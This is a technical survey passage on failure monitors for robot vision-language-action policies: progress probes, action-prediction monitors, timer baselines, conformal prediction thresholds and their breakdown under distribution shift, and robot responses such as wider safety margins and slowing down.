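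### Falling behind schedule

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, use a VLA's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. They label each step *t* of a successful run of length *T* with the remaining fraction, 1 − t/T. They then fit a linear formula, or probe, that predicts this fraction from the activations *z*. The score compares the estimate with the fraction that should remain by then, where μ is the average length of a successful run:

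s = (wᵀz + b) − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 100, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

The probe adds only 0.026 milliseconds per check because the policy has already computed the activations. Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video, takes 550 milliseconds.

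The formula also includes elapsed time. If a run is still going at step 300, the last term is 1 − 300/200, or −0.5. The score would then be 0.5 even if the probe output zero, its value for a finished task. A long enough run will therefore raise an alarm almost regardless of the activations.

### One comparison in simulation

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared these designs on π0.5, using six simulated tasks and 600 test runs, half of them failures. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, using the highest score in each run. For the last column, they trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible splits.

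| Monitor | Input | Trained on failures? | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image density | Images | No | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| FIPER, random network distillation only | Images | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FAIL-Detect, logpZO | Activations | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| STAC | Planned actions | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| FIPER, action entropy only | Planned actions | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAFE, simple network | Activations | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
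| SAFE, recurrent network | Activations | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Progress Probes | Activations | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Images | Yes | 0.92 | Not tested |

The three scores that measure unfamiliarity each lost more than 0.2 on unseen tasks, which would make sense if a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not it is going well. Action entropy and progress lost much less, and progress did so without any examples of failure.

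However, the tasks were new only to the monitors. The researchers had fine-tuned π0.5 on all six, so the results don't show how well a monitor would work when the task is also new to the policy.

STAC was no better than guessing here, although it had done well in Agia's tests. *SAFE* found similar differences between policies on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.85 for π0-FAST and 0.48 for π0. Engineers therefore can't assume a monitor that works on one policy will work on another.

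The next table shows timing, as the share of failures caught by each point in the run at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

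The simple SAFE network had the best AUROC and caught the most failures by the end of a run, but it caught only 8% of them by the halfway point. The recurrent version caught more than four times as many by then. Some of the early misses may be unavoidable, since a robot that drops a cup near the end may have done nothing wrong in the first quarter. These figures don't show how many alarms came before the mistake.

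### Results on a real arm

Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the monitors on a real Franka arm, with ten successes and ten failures for each of six tasks. They marked by hand the moment each failure occurred and measured how well the scores separated the steps after a failure from all other steps. The monitors' training included the task in every column except the third.

| Task | Progress Probes | Progress Probes, unseen task | FAIL-Detect, logpZO | SAFE, simple network | Robometer, fine-tuned |
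|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Lift one of two spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

No monitor was reliable on every task. The strangest result is for pouring beans, where Progress Probes did far worse than guessing after training on the task but well without it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. That could explain a weak signal, but not why leaving the task out of training would help. With only 20 runs per task, a few unusual runs can change a figure considerably. (The paper also gives averages over the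 six tasks, but some of them do not match the per-task figures.)

### Predicting the result of the next action

An image of a gripper beside a cup can look normal even if the next planned movement will knock the cup over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the planned action as well as the current image.

The monitor uses two networks, trained one after the other. The first, the detector, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and turns the list into a risk between 0 and 1. Its training target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The detector is then frozen, and the second network, the predictor, learns to predict from the current list and the planned actions what the list will be after those actions. The frozen detector turns this prediction into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current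 or the future risk exceeds its threshold.

The table compares ReAP with the best of up to eight other monitors on each measure.

| Policy and test suite | Time-weighted accuracy, best other | Time-weighted accuracy, ReAP | Balanced accuracy, best other | Balanced accuracy, ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.622 | 0.701 | 0.808 | 0.770 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.865 |
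| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.815 | 0.785 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.578 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.779 |

ReAP had the best time-weighted accuracy in all four settings. In three of them, another monitor had better balanced accuracy, and ReAP led on the time-weighted measure because its alarms came earlier. ReAP still raised many false alarms. In one test with OpenVLA, it flagged 62 of 75 failures and 21 of 75 successes.

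The predictor uses the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.618.

On three tasks left out of training, ReAP's time-weighted accuracy was only 0.568, compared with 0.556 for the recurrent version of SAFE and 0.552 for random network distillation. The ReAP and SAFE results varied so much between repetitions that these differences mean little.

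On a real two-armed robot, ReAP scored higher than the simple SAFE network on stacking plates (0.818 vs. 0.801) and picking up cubes (0.718 vs. 0.572), but lower on folding cloth (0.603 vs. 0.624). The researchers recorded the alarms but didn't use them to stop the robot, so the test doesn't show whether acting on them would have prevented any failures.

### A timer with no sensors

An alarm at any point in a failed run usually counts as a true positive. If successful runs end as soon as the task is done and failed ones continue, long runs are mostly failures. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that the cumulative sum of STAC's distances detects failures mainly because they last longer.

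*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a timer could achieve in this way by replacing each monitor's score with the number of elapsed steps and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged.

The best balanced accuracy a timer can reach follows from the run lengths. Let *F*_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that last at most τ steps, and *F*_F(τ) the same share for failed runs. A timer set to τ flags every run that lasts longer than τ and no others. Its true-positive rate is therefore 1 − *F*_F(τ), and its true-negative rate is *F*_S(τ). The average of the two is

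balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ))

If D⁺ is the largest value of *F*_S(τ) − *F*_F(τ) at any τ, no timer can do better than

½ (1 + D⁺)

When successful and failed runs have the same distribution of lengths, D⁺ is 0 and the ceiling is 0.5, no better than guessing. D⁺ is 1 when every success ends before the shortest failure does, and a timer can then classify every run correctly. In Agia's chair-pushing runs, for example, the successes lasted 12 to 24 steps and the failures 40 to 84, so an alarm at step 30 would have classified all 20 runs correctly.

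Li and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 25 sets of runs released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. The ceiling shows how much of a monitor's score run length alone could explain, but a high ceiling doesn't prove that the monitor relies on run length.

Li and colleagues also ran the timer through FIPER's procedure, which sets the threshold from successful runs. Their results for FIPER differ slightly from the original ones because they reran the code.

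| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, timer | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

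The timer matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. In PushT, every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. Both methods caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER wrongly flagged 56% of the successes, while the timer flagged only 6%.

On time-weighted accuracy, by contrast, the timer was never significantly better than FIPER, and it was clearly worse at stacking and at folding the pretzel because its alarms came late. This supports the measure, which Römer and colleagues proposed, but a timer can still score well on it. A timer set with knowledge of the test runs could have reached 0.570 on PushT and 0.646 on stacking, slightly above FIPER on both.

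FIPER also did more than detect unusually long runs. Li and colleagues checked how often its alarms came after a run had already lasted longer than 95% of the successful runs used to calibrate the threshold. Among the failures FIPER caught, this happened in only 21% for PushT and 3% for stacking, but in 70% for the small chair-pushing test.

To confirm that the stopping rule was responsible, Li and colleagues tested a VLA called GR00T N1.7 in 816 new simulated runs. With the same policy and timer, the timer's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all runs continued to the same time limit and 0.965 when successful runs stopped as soon as they succeeded.

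SAFE anticipated this problem and, in its tests, cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. In its π0-FAST data, every failure reached the 104-step limit and no success did, so a timer had a perfect AUROC on full runs. On the shortened runs, the timer's AUROC was 0.59, and the AUROC of a simple score based on the policy's action probabilities fell from 0.88 to 0.63. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained classifiers.

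They did not test Progress Probes or ReAP either. Progress Probes involves elapsed time in its score and ReAP in its training targets, so a timer would be a useful comparison for each.

On a real robot, a simple timer can identify many failures. If deliveries normally take ten minutes, for example, an alarm can sound after fifteen. But the timer can't warn that the robot is heading for a canal two minutes into the trip. A more complex monitor is worth installing only if it improves on the timer.

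### Comparing runs at the same moment

A fairer test compares only runs still going at a given step. These runs have all lasted equally long, so a timer scores exactly 0.5. Li and colleagues ran this test at a quarter of the maximum run length. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 for sorting, 0.601 for stacking, 0.533 for PushT and 0.669 for the pretzel. The PushT result was not distinguishable from chance. Too few successful chair-pushing runs remained to calculate a figure. On ten sets of simulated PushT runs released with Sentinel, STAC scored between 0.49 and 0.63.

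Li and colleagues also compared a predictor trained on the robot's state and actions with one that added a measure of how unfamiliar the camera images were. They froze both predictors and tested them on 1,248 new simulated runs of two tasks, all 60 steps long. Adding the image measure raised the AUROC by 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0062), less than the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

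Cameras may still be useful for predicting failure. The policy chooses its actions from camera images, so the actions already carry some visual information. The test also covered only one way of scoring images.

In a much smaller test, Li and colleagues scored the 20 chair-pushing runs by image unfamiliarity alone, using only the early part of each run, before any had ended, and got an AUROC of 0.94. That may only be because the failed runs started with the chair in less familiar positions. Blurring the recorded images raised the unfamiliarity scores but lowered the AUROC to 0.47, and blacking out a quarter of each image lowered it to 0.33. A dirty lens could therefore raise the score on every run and hide the difference between successful and failed runs.

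### Before or after the mistake?

A warning has to come before the mistake, and detection time doesn't measure whether it does. An alarm 40% of the way through a run is early if the robot drops the cup at 60% and late if the robot drops it at 20%.

Liu and colleagues gave images from the failed LIBERO-10 runs to a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to estimate when each failure began. They then measured how far ahead of that moment each monitor's first alarm came, as a share of the run's length. Negative values mean the alarm came after the failure began. The averages cover only the failures each monitor caught.

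| Monitor and policy | Failures caught | Average lead | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, OpenVLA | 61 of 75 | +8.1% | 0.770 |
| SAFE (simple network), OpenVLA | 37 of 75 | −5.0% | 0.687 |
| FIPER, OpenVLA | 51 of 75 | −48.7% | 0.808 |
| ReAP, π0 | 47 of 60 | +4.5% | 0.865 |
| SAFE (simple network), π0 | 51 of 60 | −1.9% | 0.869 |
| FIPER, π0 | 51 of 60 | −17.7% | 0.866 |
| Diff-DAgger, π0 | 59 of 60 | +12.0% | 0.531 |

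ReAP was the only monitor in the table with both a positive average lead and reasonable accuracy. Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own training loss as a score, had a longer lead with π0, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. A monitor that raises an alarm early in almost every run will appear to give plenty of warning. FIPER had the best balanced accuracy with OpenVLA, but its alarms came almost half a run too late on average.

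Failed runs in this test lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π0. The starting points are only a model's estimates, and the average lead can be positive even when most alarms come too late to be useful. For example, if one alarm comes 60% of a run early and four come 5% late, the average lead is still 8%. Engineers would need to know what share of failures had an alarm early enough for their robot to stop.

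## How is the alarm threshold set, and does its guarantee hold in deployment?

Engineers usually set the threshold with conformal prediction, which picks it from the scores of held-out runs. If those runs were successful, the method limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but not how many failures it misses. The limit on false alarms holds only if deployment resembles the held-out runs. In one simulated test on a different set of tasks, scores crossed a threshold built for a 10% error rate at 39% of checks.

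### Counting places in a sorted list

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers record *n* successful trips that played no part in training, and keep one score for each. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *a*, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

With 19 trips and a rate of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. The next successful trip adds a 20th score, which exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the top two. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, the probability of this is 2/20, or 10%. For *n* trips and a rate of *a*, the probability is at most (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), and rounding *k* up to a whole number keeps this at or below *a*.

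With too few trips, the rule gives no usable threshold. For nine trips and a rate of 5%, *k* is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores. Using the highest score would not achieve the 5% rate, because the next trip has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 trips, and a rate of 1% needs at least 99. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER, the monitor that requires both unfamiliar observations and unclear actions, and averaged its results over rates from 1% to 10%. They had only ten held-out runs for each real-robot task, enough for a finite threshold only at the 10% setting.

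The 10% is also an average over all the sets of trips the engineers might have recorded. With 19 trips, there is about an 8% chance that the recorded trips are so unusually smooth that the threshold flags more than 20% of later successful trips. With 400 trips, the share flagged will rarely be more than three percentage points away from 10%.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 19 recorded scores and the new one is equally likely, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which trip was new. This assumption holds for independent trips under the same conditions but fails for the robot's first trip in snow.

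### False alarms, not missed failures

The calculation doesn't depend on how well the score separates failures from successes. If the monitor gave every trip a random score, a 10% threshold would still flag 10% of successful trips, as promised, but it would catch only 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues therefore prove a limit only on the chance that FIPER flags a new successful run under familiar conditions.

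Engineers could limit missed failures by applying the same rule to failed runs. Römer and colleagues decided against this because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many ways to fail. Showing that a miss rate is low also takes many trials.

### One threshold for a whole run

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5% chance at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one. The usual solution is to keep only the highest score from each held-out run and apply the rule to those. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) did this with 50 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its threshold was the second highest of the 50 scores. STAC's running total never falls, so its final score in each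 run is also its highest, and Agia could use that instead.

Other monitors let the threshold vary over the run, as FAIL-Detect does. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), it follows the typical score μₜ at each step *t*:

thresholdₜ = μₜ + b

Engineers set *b* by measuring the largest gap between each held-out run and the typical curve, then choosing a value that covers the gap in a share 1 − *a* of the runs. Suppose *b* is 0.8, and the typical score is 1 while an arm moves through empty space and 3 while it grasps. A score of 2.5 then raises an alarm in empty space but not during a grasp.

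*Robot-WATCHDOG* omits the small correction that uses *n* + 1 instead of *n*, so it describes its error rate as approximate. With 20 runs and a target of 10%, the threshold is then the 18th value instead of the 19th, which raises the chance of a false alarm to 3/21, or 14%.

A third design sets a separate threshold at each step, using only that step's scores. It offers no guarantee for the whole run. Römer and colleagues compared all three designs on FIPER's five tasks.

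| Threshold | Limits false alarms per run? | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Typical curve plus *b* | Yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate at each step | No | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

FIPER's main results came from the design without a guarantee. The other two designs also flagged a larger share of successful runs than their targets of 1% to 10%, but the test runs included deliberately changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

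Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because a change in conditions can also change a robot's speed. A robot that moves slowly in an unfamiliar kitchen may still be reaching for a cup at a step where a time-varying threshold is already set for the grasp.

### A robot that asks when two plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a confidence for each of the five.

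To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example instructions and labeled the correct option for each. Each example's score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option. The rule above picks a threshold *q* from these scores. In a new situation, the robot's prediction set contains every option whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

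Suppose *q* is 0.85, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.15. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.60 to the plastic bowl, 0.25 to the metal one and less than 0.15 to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl had received 0.90, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

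This guarantee limits how often the correct option is missing from the set, and so how often the robot makes a wrong choice. It does not limit how often the robot asks needlessly, which is like the false alarms that a failure monitor's guarantee limits. It holds even for a poor language model, because lower confidence in correct options leads to larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was correct in about 87% of cases with each of two models, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

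In a task with several steps, each choice affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one example and score it by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. The same threshold then applies at every step.

In 50 trials of this version, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The plans were correct in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. The arm completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their total reaches a set level, had the same planning success but asked at 72% of steps.

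On the real kitchen robot, 87% of plans were correct but 76% of tasks succeeded, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it selects, that the description of the scene is accurate, and that the person answers correctly.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) found that KnowNo often asked about instructions that were already clear. Before choosing an option, its own planner retrieves similar past examples, with explanations of which options were valid, and reasons about the new instruction. The table gives results with GPT-4 on 200 household instructions, many of them involving safety. The target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

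| Result | KnowNo | Introspective planning, conformal | Introspective planning, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong when it acted without asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target but was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted without asking for help. This can happen because the guarantee averages over all instructions, including the many on which the robot did ask. An operator who wants unsupervised actions to be right 85% of the time would have to check those actions separately. The version with no guarantee did better on all three measures.

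On 100 instructions with new objects and scenes, KnowNo's success rate was 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5. One hundred instructions are too few to tell whether the 80% reflects a real shortfall.

Later work kept the basic method. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends it to teams of robots and to tasks with several acceptable plans, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) builds conformal prediction into the language model's fine-tuning.

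### When deployment differs from the held-out runs

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured two ways in which exchangeability fails. Their score is the disagreement between the actions a VLA plans for four wordings of the same instruction. Typical scores were about twice as high on LIBERO's Spatial tasks as on its Object tasks. A threshold set on Object for a 10% error rate therefore flagged 39% of checks on Spatial, and the monitor called for help in half of all runs.

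The second failure occurred when the robot acted on the score. In one version of the system, the robot replans more often when its score is high. With a threshold set on runs from the same suite, scores exceeded the threshold at 15.6% of checks when the robot replanned on a fixed schedule, and at 33.3% when it replanned according to the score. The rate rose in every task.

The delivery robot would have the same problem. Suppose its route has 100 meters of easy sidewalk and 10 meters of cobblestones. At a constant 2 meters per second, 9% of its images show cobblestones. If high scores make it slow to 0.5 meters per second on the cobblestones, that share rises to 29%, so a larger share of its images will have high scores even though the street is the same. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect in groups of robots, where updating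 the safety margins changes how the robots move and can invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. Li and colleagues claim their guarantee only for a monitor that checks on a fixed schedule and does not affect the robot's actions, which excludes gating.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that slow changes, such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators, can also make a threshold's error rate wrong, so engineers may need to set the threshold again during a long deployment.

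A shift can make the threshold unreliable even when the score still separates failures from successes well. Lee and Har set thresholds on ordinary LIBERO runs and applied them unchanged after altering the scenes. On the Spatial tasks with a new background, one score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.948. An AUROC that high guarantees that some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.84, but the threshold set on ordinary runs reached only 0.682. It either missed more than 60% of failures or flagged more than 60% of successes.

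### Adding deliberately perturbed runs

One remedy is to make the held-out runs more varied. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from SAFE, the classifier trained on a VLA's internal features, and added runs with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions to train the detector, set its threshold, or both. They tested each version under stronger changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting on a real Franka arm.

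The table shows results averaged over target error rates from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The paper's term for "swept area" is ROC-AUC.

| Policy | Measure | Clean runs only | Perturbed runs for threshold | Perturbed runs for detector | Perturbed runs for both | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
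| π0, real arm | F1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0, real arm | Swept area | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | Swept area | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0 |
| π0, simulated | F1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| π0, simulated | Swept area | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | F1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
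| OpenVLA, simulated | Swept area | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |

The swept area is not comparable with the AUROC values elsewhere in the literature. An ordinary AUROC uses every possible threshold, so a monitor that treats all runs alike scores 0.5. Rajaprakash and colleagues vary the target error rate and count only the area under the part of the curve that those settings reach, so the same monitor scores 0. A swept area of 0.38 is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. Part of an improvement in swept area may also come from thresholds that cover a wider range of false-positive rates, rather than from better separation of failures from successes.

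Using perturbed runs for both purposes improved on clean runs in every row. But with π0 on the real arm, every version had a lower F1 than raising an alarm in every run would. At a target error rate of 10%, the detector built on clean runs had an F1 of 0.17, which implies that it caught about one failure in ten. Using perturbed runs for both purposes raised F1 to 0.30, which implies roughly one in five.

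In simulation, adding every kind of perturbation the researchers had tried, including changes in lighting and table texture, generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. A detector trained in simulation, with its threshold set on perturbed runs of the real arm, had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one built entirely on the smaller set of real runs.

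Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method makes the held-out runs more like the ones they expect in deployment but does not restore exchangeability. Performance may still drop under a change they did not anticipate.

### Correcting the threshold for a shift

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods that adjust for a known shift in advance from methods that react after errors occur. Weighted conformal prediction does the first. Each held-out run counts in proportion to how much more common its conditions are in deployment:

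w(x) = p_deployment(x) / p_held-out(x)

Suppose 80 of the delivery robot's 100 held-out trips were dry and 20 were wet. If the threshold flags 5% of successful dry trips and 30% of successful wet ones, it flags 10% overall. If half of the trips in deployment are wet, the overall rate rises to 17.5%. Weighting each wet trip by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each dry trip by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 raises the threshold until the overall rate is about 10% again.

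The engineers need to know how common each condition will be, and the scores within each condition must keep the same distribution. If the held-out trips include none in snow, weighting cannot correct for that. For camera images, the ratio is much harder to estimate than a share of wet days, and *Conformal Policy Control* reports that this difficulty has held back practical use.

Adaptive methods need no description of the shift. The best-known rule, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the working error rate after each result:

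aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − errorₜ)

Here *a* is the target, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and errorₜ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 after a successful trip without one. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one false alarm lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, which raises the threshold. Nine successful trips without a false alarm then bring the working rate back to 10%.

The rule controls only the long-run average, so a sudden change can still cause many errors before the threshold adjusts. The rule also requires knowing whether each alarm was false, but if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the trip would have succeeded. In a new district where successful and failed trips both score higher, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms will also make the monitor miss more failures.

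### How many alarms are real?

Even when the guarantee holds, most alarms can be false if failures are rare. But failures were common in the test of Progress Probes, where half of the runs failed. The monitor caught 64% of failures with a 5% false-positive rate. In 1,000 such runs, it would flag 320 of the 500 failures and 25 of the 500 successes, so 320 of its 345 alarms, or 93%, would be real.

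Now suppose that only one run in a hundred fails. In 10,000 runs, the monitor flags 64 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 64 of its 559 alarms, about 11%, are real, although neither of its error rates has changed. In general,

share of real alarms = f × TPR / (f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR)

where *f* is the share of runs that fail, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For half of the alarms to be real at one failure in a hundred, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.65%. Setting a threshold for that rate takes more than 150 successful held-out runs, and a higher threshold would catch fewer than 64% of the failures.

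Monitors that check every image need far lower false-alarm rates. At ten images a second, a robot checks 36,000 images an hour, so a rate of 0.1% per image produces 36 false alarms an hour. These may come in bursts, so they may cause fewer than 36 separate stops. To average one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the rate would have to be one in 288,000 images, and the rule would need at least 287,999 exchangeable images to set the threshold. Eight hours of video contains that many images, but successive images of the same street are not exchangeable with images of a new street.

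## What should the robot do when the alarm fires?

The robot should respond in the mildest way that keeps it safe without relying on the output in doubt. It might keep a wider margin, slow down, switch to a simpler controller, ask a person or stop. The response must be possible from wherever the robot is when the alarm fires, so engineers have to plan for it in advance. In a simulated test of a taxiing aircraft whose responses were planned this way, more than 80% of the emergency stops prevented a real failure. Tests on physical robots have been small.

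### Wider margins

Engineers often keep robots clear of hazards with a control barrier function. This is a number *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. If the delivery robot must stay half a meter from the canal, *h* can be its distance to the edge minus 0.5. The controller then limits how fast *h* may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

With α = 0.8 per second, a robot heading straight for the canal may travel at up to 2 meters per second 3 meters from the edge, but only 0.4 meters per second when it is 1 meter away. At each step, the controller picks the permitted action closest to the policy's output.

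The robot has only an estimate of its distance, though, and near the boundary a small error can make an unsafe state look safe. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) therefore subtracts a margin:

h̃ = h − L × q

Here *q* is an error radius that conformal prediction calculates from held-out data, and *L* is the most that *h* can change per unit of error. In the canal example, *L* is 1. The radius is larger in situations where the estimates tend to be worse. At an estimated distance of 3 meters, a radius of 0.4 meters limits the robot to 1.68 meters per second, and a radius of 1.2 meters limits it to 1.04.

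An overconfident uncertainty radius gives too small a margin. Suppose a robot stops when its estimated distance to an edge, minus the radius, falls to 0.5 meters. If it overestimates the distance by 1.2 meters but its radius is only 0.4, it stops at an estimate of 0.9 meters, when it is already 0.3 meters past the edge. With a radius of 1.2 meters, it would stop at an estimate of 1.7, half a meter before the edge.

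A safety margin of two predicted standard deviations is too small if the model underestimates its uncertainty. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.2 meters, the margin is 0.4 meters. When that prediction is correct and the errors follow a bell curve, an error exceeds the margin in the dangerous direction about 2% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 meters, this happens 25% of the time. A margin based on an ensemble's spread shrinks to almost zero when all the members make the same mistake, because their predictions barely differ.

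Recent work mostly tries to avoid needlessly wide margins. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses an error interval that varies with the robot's state, and *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates its margin from an ensemble of dynamics models.

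### Slowing down

A vehicle moving at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *t* and slows at a rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 meters per second squared, a robot moving at 15 meters per second needs about 26 meters to stop. At 30 meters per second it needs 90 meters, more than three times as far.

A correct alarm can come too late. If a car is traveling at 30 meters per second when the alarm fires 60 meters from an obstacle, it will still be moving at about 19 meters per second (68 kilometers per hour) when it hits. Waiting for the alarm to persist over five images, at ten images a second, would remove some false alarms but add 12 meters to the stopping distance.

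Slowing down early makes a later alarm more useful. From 22 meters per second, the same car stops in about 51 meters, so an alarm at 60 meters would come in time. Engineers could set two thresholds, a low one that slows the car and a high one that makes it brake hard. A false alarm at the low threshold would cause little delay, since driving 220 meters at 22 meters per second instead of 30 takes less than three extra seconds.

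With a detector that finds unknown objects only within 50 meters, the car should not exceed about 78 kilometers per hour.

Kahn and colleagues tested this response on a small physical quadrotor, which slowed down when its networks' collision predictions differed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) describes a simulated robot that avoided unfamiliar pedestrians more cautiously than familiar ones.

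A robot can also change where it goes. *SCALE* (2024) describes a navigation system that predicts how unfamiliar each possible next place will look and steers toward the most familiar one, and evaluates it in three outdoor environments. In *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), a learned planner drove a robot toward a doorway while the door blocked most of its view, and the robot collided. With a safety controller added, the robot first turned in place to see more, then went through. That controller used a computed set of safe states, not an uncertainty score, but turning to look would also make sense for a robot whose score is high because its view is poor.

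### Switching to a simpler controller

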